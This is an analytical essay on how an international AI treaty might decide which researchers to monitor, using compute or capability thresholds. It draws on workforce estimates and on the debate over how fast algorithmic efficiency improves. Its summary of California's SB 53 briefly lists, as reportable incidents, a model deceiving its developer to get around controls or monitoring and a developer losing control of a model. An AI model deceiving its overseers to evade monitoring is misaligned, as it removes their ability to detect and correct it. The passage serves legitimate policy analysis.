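# Compute thresholds and capability thresholds for deciding which AI workers a treaty covers

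## What does it mean to cover AI workers by a compute or a capability threshold?

A compute threshold is a legal line based on the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. Lawmakers have so far mostly used compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group, 2025) gives the examples of 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110. Such thresholds determine which models, and through them which companies, are subject to legal duties.

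An international agreement to halt or slow AI development might let inspectors interview researchers, track where they work, or place auditors in their offices. It would then need a rule for who is subject to these measures, and the people the rule selects are the covered personnel. A compute threshold and a capability threshold could cover the same people when the agreement is signed but quite different people five years later, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability.

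### Training runs and the units for measuring them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the automated process that adjusts these parameters. Developers usually start with pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from huge datasets. They then adjust the model further in post-training, for instance by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). A training run is one complete training process.

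Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. These totals are very large, so people write them as powers of ten. Raising the exponent by one means ten times more compute, so 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times 10^22 FLOP.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) distinguishes the total FLOP a run consumes from the FLOP per second a machine can deliver. Treaty drafts need both measures. Speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts that capacity at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen such chips deliver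 about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Both times assume that the chips always run at their rated speed. Half that speed is closer to practice and would double both times.

### Why an agreement might monitor people

Chips are the obvious thing to control because training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, and a handful of firms make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) rated the inputs to AI on how easily an authority can detect them, block access to them and count them, and on how concentrated their supply is. Compute scored high on all four. Algorithms, the methods that turn chips and data into a working model, scored low on ease of detection, and once published they can spread with almost no effort.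 Talent scored medium on ease of detection and low on ease of counting.

An agreement that controls only chips doesn't restrict progress in algorithms, which lets developers do the same job with fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research too, and asks how governments could check compliance. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these innovations came from work on fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so researchers are one of the few things left to observe.

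This argument is limited because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A group that wants to advance frontier AI therefore eventually needs more chips, which makes it easier to find. Monitoring people can supplement monitoring chips but not replace it.

Verification that relies on people has advantages as a supplement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of which rest mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. The reasoning is that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, and a group that size struggles to keep a secret. These measures need no new technology, so governments could start them at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.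 *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also includes interviews in the inspections it proposes for AI developers.

Any rule about people has two weaknesses. First, a violator can limit a secret project to a few well-vetted people. Second, AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Scher points out that once they can do most of it, a secret project will need chips but hardly any human experts. A list of covered researchers is most useful before that point.

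A treaty burdens the AI workers it lists. Sastry and colleagues hold that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit the governance of talent, and Scher warns that monitoring without adequate safeguards could serve political repression. Covering too many people is intrusive and may be politically impossible, but covering too few misses the work the rule was meant to catch.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals. Only one, the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has both a compute threshold and monitoring of researchers' employment. Four of the eight state a compute threshold, and their outright bans on training begin between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two include employment monitoring, both with Aaron Scher as first author.

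### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced the draft in November 2025. The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the controls. The draft sets three numerical limits on training, which that body could revise.

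| Limit in the draft | Training compute | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Runs above it need approval and come under monitoring |

A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first hand over the training code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, on site, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. The post-training limit deals mainly with models that existed before the agreement. Many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and are already public, so a ban on using them would not work, but the parties can still forbid large modifications.

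These limits are low by the standards of the industry. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model when the draft appeared, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run at the Strict Threshold at around a million dollars. The draft also requires owners to move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university laboratory. Half of the innovations in Barnett's analysis needed less than half that much hardware, and about a tenth of the Monitored Threshold in FLOP. Much of the research that makes training more efficient could therefore continue without reaching any of the draft's limits on chips or training.

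This is why the draft also restricts research and provides for interviews, employment monitoring and resident auditors. It chooses the people by their past or present field of research, not by FLOP. A rule that ties covered personnel to 10^24 FLOP, or any other number, is an inference from how the draft treats training runs, not one of its provisions.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they settle for limiting training compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can confidently predict capabilities before training. A developer can measure a dangerous capability only after the model exists. Training compute tracks cost and can be estimated in advance, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips.

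Training compute tracks capability less well, because better data and algorithms can make a model stronger than one trained with more compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that pre-training compute, an early yardstick for regulation, has become less important relative to reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. The paper defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This is a capability threshold that rises as the best systems improve.

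The draft also defines superintelligence by capability, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It then presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A FLOP count, which the parties can prove in a dispute, therefore stands in for the capability they fear. *The California Report* describes thresholds in general as this kind of compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what an authority can measure.

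### From a number to a person

A FLOP count describes a training run, so a rule that uses one to decide which workers are covered has to link runs to people. It must identify the runs that cross the threshold, then the organisations behind those runs, and then particular roles within those organisations.

California's SB 53 (2025) already sets out most of the steps from a compute threshold to a list of workers. The text archived by AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is a person, in practice a company, that has trained such a model or begun to. The act also refers to reports by "covered employees", a class of workers under the state's Labor Code. The choice made at each step changes which workers are on the list.

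**Which computation counts.** Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then spends 4 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. SB 53 adds later training to the original run, and by that method the total is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over a threshold of 10^24. If the rule counts each run separately, the laboratory is under the threshold. The MIRI draft would also cover this laboratory, because the reinforcement learning alone is four times the draft's post-training limit. None of these methods counts the many small experiments before the main run unless the rule says so.

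The developer may not own the chips, so a rule has to state whether "the organisation" includes the cloud provider. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues infer that Microsoft's staff are missing from the list of contributors. The rule also has to state whether an intention to train is enough, because a rule that applied only to finished runs would not cover workers until the model had been trained.

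Baker and colleagues note that published contributor lists probably leave out data-centre builders, maintenance crews and suppliers' staff, all of whom could report a violation. Whether a treaty's list of workers should include them depends on the list's purpose. If it is meant to help detect violations, electricians belong on it because they can reveal a hidden data centre. If it is meant to track people who know how to make training cheaper, it must include algorithm researchers, even those who never touch a large run, but has no need to include electricians.

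A rule that covers only current staff would also miss people who leave. A researcher who resigns the day after a training run ends still has the know-how, and is the most important person to cover.

### The two rules

With the steps laid out, both rules can be put exactly.

The compute rule covers anyone who holds or has held a listed role in an organisation that has carried out, is carrying out or plans a training run of at least C FLOP. C is a number, such as 10^24, that does not change from year to year.

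The capability rule covers a person who holds, or has held, a listed role in an organisation tied to a fixed level of capability, K. K might be a score on a set of tests or the ability to do a specified dangerous task. The amount of compute used in training does not affect who is covered.

Under an agreement like MIRI's, the choice of C would determine which workers the compute rule covers and how much the list grows. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, so setting C at that level would cover people who worked on such runs before the agreement, any violators, and anyone working under an exception for activities the coalition considers safe. Few people would be added later. Setting C at 10^22 would also cover the staff of every approved and monitored run, and the list would keep growing as new groups applied for permission.

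The capability rule has a different complication, in the words "tied to". They can mean two things.

On the existing-model reading, the rule covers people who work on a model that has capability K, so it covers nobody until some model reaches K. If K is superintelligence, the rule covers nobody until the event the agreement is supposed to prevent has happened. A lower K gives earlier warning. But if the developer of the first model to reach K releases its parameters to the public, everyone who then modifies a copy is arguably working on a model with that capability, and the number of people covered could go from zero to a great many within days.

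On the ability reading, the rule covers people in organisations that could build a model with capability K, whether or not they have done so. It can therefore cover them before they build it. But an inspector cannot observe this ability directly and has to estimate it from the organisation's chips, methods and staff. The estimate depends mainly on how much training compute K currently requires. Inspectors can draw on records of existing models for capabilities already reached, but they have no such record for superintelligence, and MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take. The ability reading is therefore workable, if at all, only for levels that models have already reached, such as the best performance at the date of signing.

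The two kinds of threshold can also work together. SB 53 uses training compute to decide which companies it covers, then requires the large ones to set their own capability thresholds for judging when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause an approved run if the model begins to show worrying capabilities. Both use compute to decide who is supervised and capability to decide what happens next. Compute suits the first purpose because developers can tell before training starts whether they will be covered, a factor SB 53 directs the state to consider when it weighs new definitions.

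### The trade-off

Let N(C, t) be the number of people who work in groups able to carry out a training run of size C, t years after signing. The workers covered by a compute rule come from this pool. Let g be the catch-up rate, the factor by which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls each year. A capability that took C FLOP at signing then takes C/g^t after t years, so the workers covered by a capability rule, on the ability reading, come from a pool of N(C/g^t, t) people.

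The draft uses a g of about 3, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP at signing would then take about 10^23 after two years and 10^22 after a little more than four. The draft's monitoring begins only at 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week.

Any group that can manage a large run can also manage a smaller one. As long as g is above 1, then, the capability rule's pool is never smaller than the compute rule's, and the difference between them is

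N(C/g^t, t) − N(C, t).

A fixed capability threshold covers workers in groups that can match the capability that worried the negotiators, even if those groups have too little compute to reach a compute threshold. A fixed compute threshold leaves these workers out. That may keep the list of covered workers short, but the models that groups below the threshold can train get better every year. The capability threshold follows the danger, but it requires interviews and job tracking for what may be an ever larger number of people, many of them in small companies and universities.

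How much the choice of rule matters depends on g and on how steeply N rises as the required run shrinks. It hardly matters if only a few large companies can train at either level, but it matters a great deal if thousands of laboratories can afford runs just below the compute threshold. The pool covered by the compute rule may also grow, because N(C, t) can rise with C held fixed as chips become cheaper and more groups can afford a run of that size.

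## How many people would each line cover today?

On the day of signing, the same groups could cross either threshold. The compute needed to reach a given capability, C FLOP, has had no time to fall, so the groups that can match the capability are those that can carry out a run of size C. The number of people covered today therefore depends on where the negotiators set C and how many people work in those groups.

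Nobody has counted the people each line would cover. The closest substitute is a set of estimates in the notes to Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. They made these estimates to show that there are few enough top AI researchers for governments to keep track of a large share of them. The estimates cover several groups, from the inner circle of the field to anyone who knows a little about it.

### Five estimates of the AI workforce

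| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People trusted to lead a frontier training effort | Under 150 | One executive's remark in an interview |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on six contributor lists, plus an allowance for other companies |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | None given |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Staff totals at ten companies, 896,000 in all |
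| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI and software platforms, students of an online course, software developers |

The smallest figure comes from David Luan, who headed Amazon's artificial general intelligence lab. He said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large compute budget. Scher and colleagues cite this to support a common belief that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The figure is one manager's judgement, and a treaty can't list people by whether a manager would trust them with a budget. But it does suggest that interviewing a few hundred critical people could be far more useful than interviewing the same number chosen at random from the field.

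The hardware figure is much too high as a count of experts. Samsung and Huawei employ 471,000 of the 896,000 people counted, and both companies make phones and much else besides AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that the core technical staff are probably a small part of the total and that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. They include hardware workers because their draft also restricts research into better chips. As a cheaper alternative to monitoring each worker, they suggest monitoring the companies, which depend on each other so heavily that a small rogue group would struggle to make its own chips.

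For the largest group, they cite 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and about 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. The world's 47 million professional software developers give a looser upper estimate. Having an account or taking a course doesn't show that someone could help train a large model, and many people will be counted in both of the first two figures.

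In his June 2026 paper, Scher gives "tens of thousands" as a reasonable overall estimate of how many researchers are relevant to frontier development. He takes this from the 2025 figures, not from a new count. The total is several times the estimated staff of the leading companies, so it makes sense only if many of these researchers work elsewhere, such as in universities and smaller firms.

### How well does the figure of 5,000 hold up?

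The estimate for leading companies matters most because it is the only one that starts from people who worked on particular models. OpenAI named 470 contributors to GPT-5, Google 1,135 to Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 to Llama 3, DeepSeek 199 to DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba 177 to Qwen3 and Moonshot AI 168 to Kimi K2. Scher and colleagues added these to get 2,708. They then raised the total to about 5,000, so nearly half of it is an allowance for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish enough detail to count.

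The lists are hard to compare. Google credited almost seven times as many people as Moonshot AI did. It may have needed a much larger team, or it may have credited people more freely, and the totals don't show which. A contributor list also mixes roles. Someone who invented a training method may appear beside someone who prepared data or tested the finished model, though treaty members might want to monitor only the first. Each list covers one model or family of models, so it can miss colleagues who were working on the next one. A researcher who changed employers between two models could appear on two lists.

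The lists are also old. Those from Google, Meta and DeepSeek date from 2024, and Google's supplies about 42 per cent of the names. The other three date from 2025. The leading laboratories have grown quickly since then, although public figures for their staff disagree. *Anthropic*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo that the news site The Information updated in May 2026, gives around 3,000 employees, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, an estimate by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, gives 4,747 for June 2026 and 617 for 2023. Hiring between May and June is unlikely to explain the gap of about 1,700 people.

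The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff*, a 2026 blog post, puts OpenAI's staff at 4,500, with plans for 8,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that compares revenue per employee at AI companies, warns that staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic appear only sporadically and may be months old when reported. An inspector could not use public figures like these to check whether a laboratory had declared everyone it should.

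All of these totals include lawyers, sales staff and others who don't train models, so they are not directly comparable with the estimate of 5,000. OpenAI credited 470 people as contributors to GPT-5, about a tenth of the 4,500 it reportedly employed the following year. The totals still suggest that 5,000 is now too low. If half the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were technical, the two companies would have between 3,700 and 4,700 technical workers, leaving only 300 to 1,300 of the 5,000 for Google, Meta, xAI and all the Chinese laboratories. The one-half is an assumption, but a total of 10,000 or more for 2026 looks more plausible than 5,000.

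### From head counts to N(C, t)

None of these estimates sorts people by the size of training run their group could carry out, so none gives N(C, t), the number of people in groups that could carry out a run of C FLOP at time t.

The definition would have to be tighter in two places before anyone could count N. "Able" should mean that the group could finish the run within, say, a year, with its current staff and the chips it owns or can rent. Without the staff condition, any company that could afford to rent the chips would count. "Group" should mean the part of an organisation that trains models. Huawei both trains large models and makes chips, so counting the whole company would add all 208,000 of its employees to N.

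N is likely to rise steeply as C gets smaller, most obviously because smaller runs cost less. At MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 costs about $100 million, which few organisations can spend on one model, and a run of 10^22 costs about $10,000, which many university groups could find. Buying the hardware is harder than renting it, but many groups could still do so. The sixteen H100s that could finish the smaller run in a week or two cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Larger runs also take more skill, because engineers have to keep thousands of chips working together, whereas a small team can look after sixteen.

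However, the number of people should rise more slowly than the number of groups, because groups with less compute tend to be smaller. Three hundred university laboratories with ten members each would add as many people as one company with 3,000 staff.

No published source matches the head counts to levels of training compute, so any match is an inference. The estimate of 5,000 covers companies that train models such as DeepSeek-R1, at or above roughly 10^24 FLOP. Their technical staff are therefore a minimum for N at 10^24, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies and public laboratories that could also spend a million dollars on a run. At 10^22, the pool probably reaches tens of thousands. The 70,000 conference attendees roughly indicate the scale, but some are theorists who never train a large model, and many engineers who train models don't attend.

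Even if both numbers were right, we could infer little from them about how steep the curve is. Suppose N is 5,000 at 10^24 and 70,000 at 10^22. The pool then grows about 3.7 times for each tenfold cut in compute. If the 5,000 belong at 10^25 instead, it grows only about 2.4 times. Nobody has measured any part of the curve.

Measuring the curve would take a list of every organisation that owns or rents enough chips, and a staff count for each. Cloud companies know who rents from them, and the MIRI draft would require owners to declare larger clusters, so an agreement could produce much of the list. The curve would remain least certain at its lower end because, as Scher warns, inspectors could not reliably find every small cluster.

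Scher expects that, under an agreement, criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. From a starting point of 5,000 full-time researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. The list of covered personnel would not shrink to match, because both rules also cover people who used to do the work. Most people on the list would be former frontier researchers, and inspectors would mainly check that they had stayed out of the field.

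### California's covered employees

California's SB 53 already gives special protection to some employees of companies above a compute line of 10^26 operations. In the text archived by AGORA, a "covered employee" is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
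- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

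This coverage is meant to protect workers. A developer may not stop covered employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their superiors. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. SB 53 does not require these employees to sit for interviews or tell the state where they work next, though a treaty might.

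It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad and a narrow reading. On the broad reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security might qualify, because the theft of model parameters can cause a loss of property. That could include a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. The narrow reading covers only the safety team, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide between them. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of who is covered "quite narrow". AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither reading covers contractors unless a court treats long-term, full-time ones as employees.

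According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have crossed 10^26 operations by 26 January 2026. Other laboratories might have crossed that line without publishing their training compute, so the number of companies over it is also uncertain. Once a company is over the line, the protection extends to risks from its smaller general-purpose models too. The compute line determines which companies the law applies to, and their employees' responsibilities then determine which employees are covered.

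A treaty could copy this two-step structure, but it would need to describe the job differently. On the narrow reading, SB 53 leaves out a researcher who finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, unless that person also handles safety risks. That researcher would be among the most important people to cover in a treaty meant to slow AI progress.

A treaty would also need a list of the people it covers. Under SB 53, a developer can inform covered employees of their rights by posting a notice in the workplace, without working out exactly who they are. Inspectors need names to interview people or follow them from job to job. Researchers who face years of monitoring also have a reason to avoid the job title that brings it, whereas employees who fear retaliation have good reason to claim protected status.

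## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The gap between the two rules grows with the catch-up rate, g. The training compute needed for a capability K, t years after signing, is

C_K(t) = C_K(0) / g^t.

Suppose K takes 10^24 FLOP at signing. Three years later it takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP if g is 3, but only 10^21 if g is 10. At their rated speed, sixteen H100s would need almost four weeks for the larger run and less than a day for the smaller one.

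The formula measures compute in FLOP, not dollars, so it leaves out the falling price of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. The formula also uses a constant rate, though real progress comes in jumps. Researchers' estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten, which is a larger problem than either of these.

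### Catching up with a model and advancing the frontier

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates, which Scher separates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing capability with less compute. Frontier efficiency is how quickly better methods improve the best models, beyond the gains from extra compute.

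Researchers can observe catch-up directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier efficiency depends on the results of training runs that never happened, such as a run in 2012 with 2023 levels of compute, so researchers usually estimate it by training models of several sizes with one method and extrapolating to larger sizes.

Catch-up may well be faster, because a developer who is behind can train on the output of leading models and copy published methods, and already knows that the goal is achievable.

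Catch-up is also the rate that matters for coverage, because a capability rule can work only for a level that models have already reached. The catch-up rate determines how soon a group with fewer chips can match an existing model by any means, including copying from it. Frontier efficiency affects a different risk, that someone could build a model better than any existing one while staying under the compute limits.

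### Estimates of the rate

The MIRI draft's figure of about 3 matches the best-known estimate, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (reported in Tadepalli, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). That interval corresponds to a yearly fall of roughly 2× to 6×, the range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives.

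This estimate is out of date. Its data end before developers began training models to reason at length, and it leaves out post-training. It also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist who has studied the same question, argued that this assumption could bias the result badly and that the true rate might be much lower.

Scher's own estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the gains from post-training. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. For each of several scores, he picked the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly fall in compute for that score.

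The twelve slopes ranged from 2× to almost 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average weighted toward the scores with better data was about 60×. After considering other research, Scher estimated 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, an elevenfold reduction, equivalent to about 47× over a full year. However, the newer model reasons before it answers and produced about seven times as much text on the same tests, so the compute needed to generate that extra text offsets part of the reduction in training compute.

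Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried several methods on one set of data. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in one generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so a year of progress saved a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in compute.

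The estimated rate depends heavily on k. When k is low, compute explains less of the improvement in models and better methods explain more. Estimating k from Llama 3.1 alone gave a rate of 20× a year, while the two earlier generations gave 4× and 5×. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all their models at once, the rate was about 3×. They also drew lines through the models that used the least compute at each capability level, much as Scher did, and got rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They trusted this method least because so few models determined each line.

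In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed this evidence in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He estimates that the compute needed falls about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence shoddy. His figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it draws on the widest range of studies.

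Tadepalli's comparison, from October 2026, gives a much lower figure, about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli was estimating how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run, for a model of whether AI research could speed itself up, and so gave half the weight to the falling cost of using a model, about 3.2× a year on a test of graduate-level science. The other half is split equally among the 2024 estimate, a similar one for image recognition, and a figure of only 1.1× for gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. The comparison leaves out Scher's data and the Rosetta Stone paper, and is weak evidence about catch-up.

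| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by | Range given | Years for 10^24 FLOP to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 5.0 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 2× to 6× | 4.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | 3.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Ho's essay for Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| Scher, for MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |

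The last column is calculated from the central figures. A capability could take five years or eighteen months to move from the draft's Strict Threshold to its Monitored Threshold.

The cluster of estimates around 3× offers only limited reassurance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three sources that put the rate at 3× or 4× and finds that they measure different things, with two covering training and one covering the cost of use. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since Scher and the Rosetta Stone paper both rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Ho contributed to three of the six rows.

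### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, challenged Scher's method in comments on the post. He first argued that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great advance on them.

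Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but still thought the drop was significant given how little data had been removed.

Shah's objection to the unstable slopes has held up better. Individual slopes ranged from almost no progress to absurdly fast progress depending on which models Scher included, which suggested to Shah that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any exact figure, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed.

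For example, the line for 45 points on the index begins with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later with a similar score and far less estimated compute. Training methods did not improve that much in a week. Scher notes that the slope stays very steep without Grok 3, but leaving out the 45-point level would cut his weighted average from 57× to about 25×, so the median is the safer figure.

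Shah also suspected that newer models look better than they are. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Scher agreed that both were important limitations. They disagreed more about models trained to reason. Scher considered a method that gets more from the same training compute to be progress like any other. Shah answered that training compute used to be a good stand-in for total cost, but no longer is if a model does much more computation for each answer.

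Scher's argument on this last point is stronger for a treaty. A rule based on training compute misses a group that trains a model with little compute and then spends heavily on running it. If the model can do something dangerous at all, the cost of each attempt may be a minor obstacle.

The two ended up with similar forecasts of how little compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to score 65 on the index. The most efficient model at that level a year earlier, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

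| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | about 13× |

Shah added that this target would probably overstate catch-up as he understands it, so he thought the underlying rate was below 13× but above 3×.

The deadline has passed, but the published evidence isn't enough to score the forecasts. Scoring them would require a list of 2026 models that reached 65 on the index as it stood when Scher and Shah made their forecasts, with a sound estimate of each model's training compute. Scher expected the mix of tests in the index to change, and a 65 on a revised index would not be comparable. Even with this data, it might not be clear which forecast was closer, because Shah's interval lies entirely inside Scher's. The data would be a better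 test of the older figure of 3× a year. At that rate, the model trained with the least compute would still have needed about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just outside Shah's interval.

### Methods that help large runs most

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

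They compared the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. They also compared an early Transformer with a modern one that has several later refinements. The refinements saved a small, roughly constant share of compute at every size tested. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cut the compute needed by about 8× at a low level of performance and 29× at a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a saving of 352×.

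The savings from another change also grew with scale. Developers following early advice had made their models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Correcting the balance, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes little difference to small runs but cuts the compute needed at the 2023 scale by a factor of about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, compared with 22,000× in the 2024 estimate. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, they suggest that progress over the same period could have been as little as 20×.

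These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, according to Ho's essay on an earlier version of the paper. The 2023 scale is more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the measured trend becomes a large error in the total. The total has already changed, since Tadepalli quotes 6,930× from what appears to be an earlier version. The share due to the two changes is more robust. They still explained most of the reconstructed progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25% in either direction.

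Scale may matter even more than they found. They treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network at each step, as a constant twofold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other studies that put the saving at 7× and 20× and found that it grew with compute.

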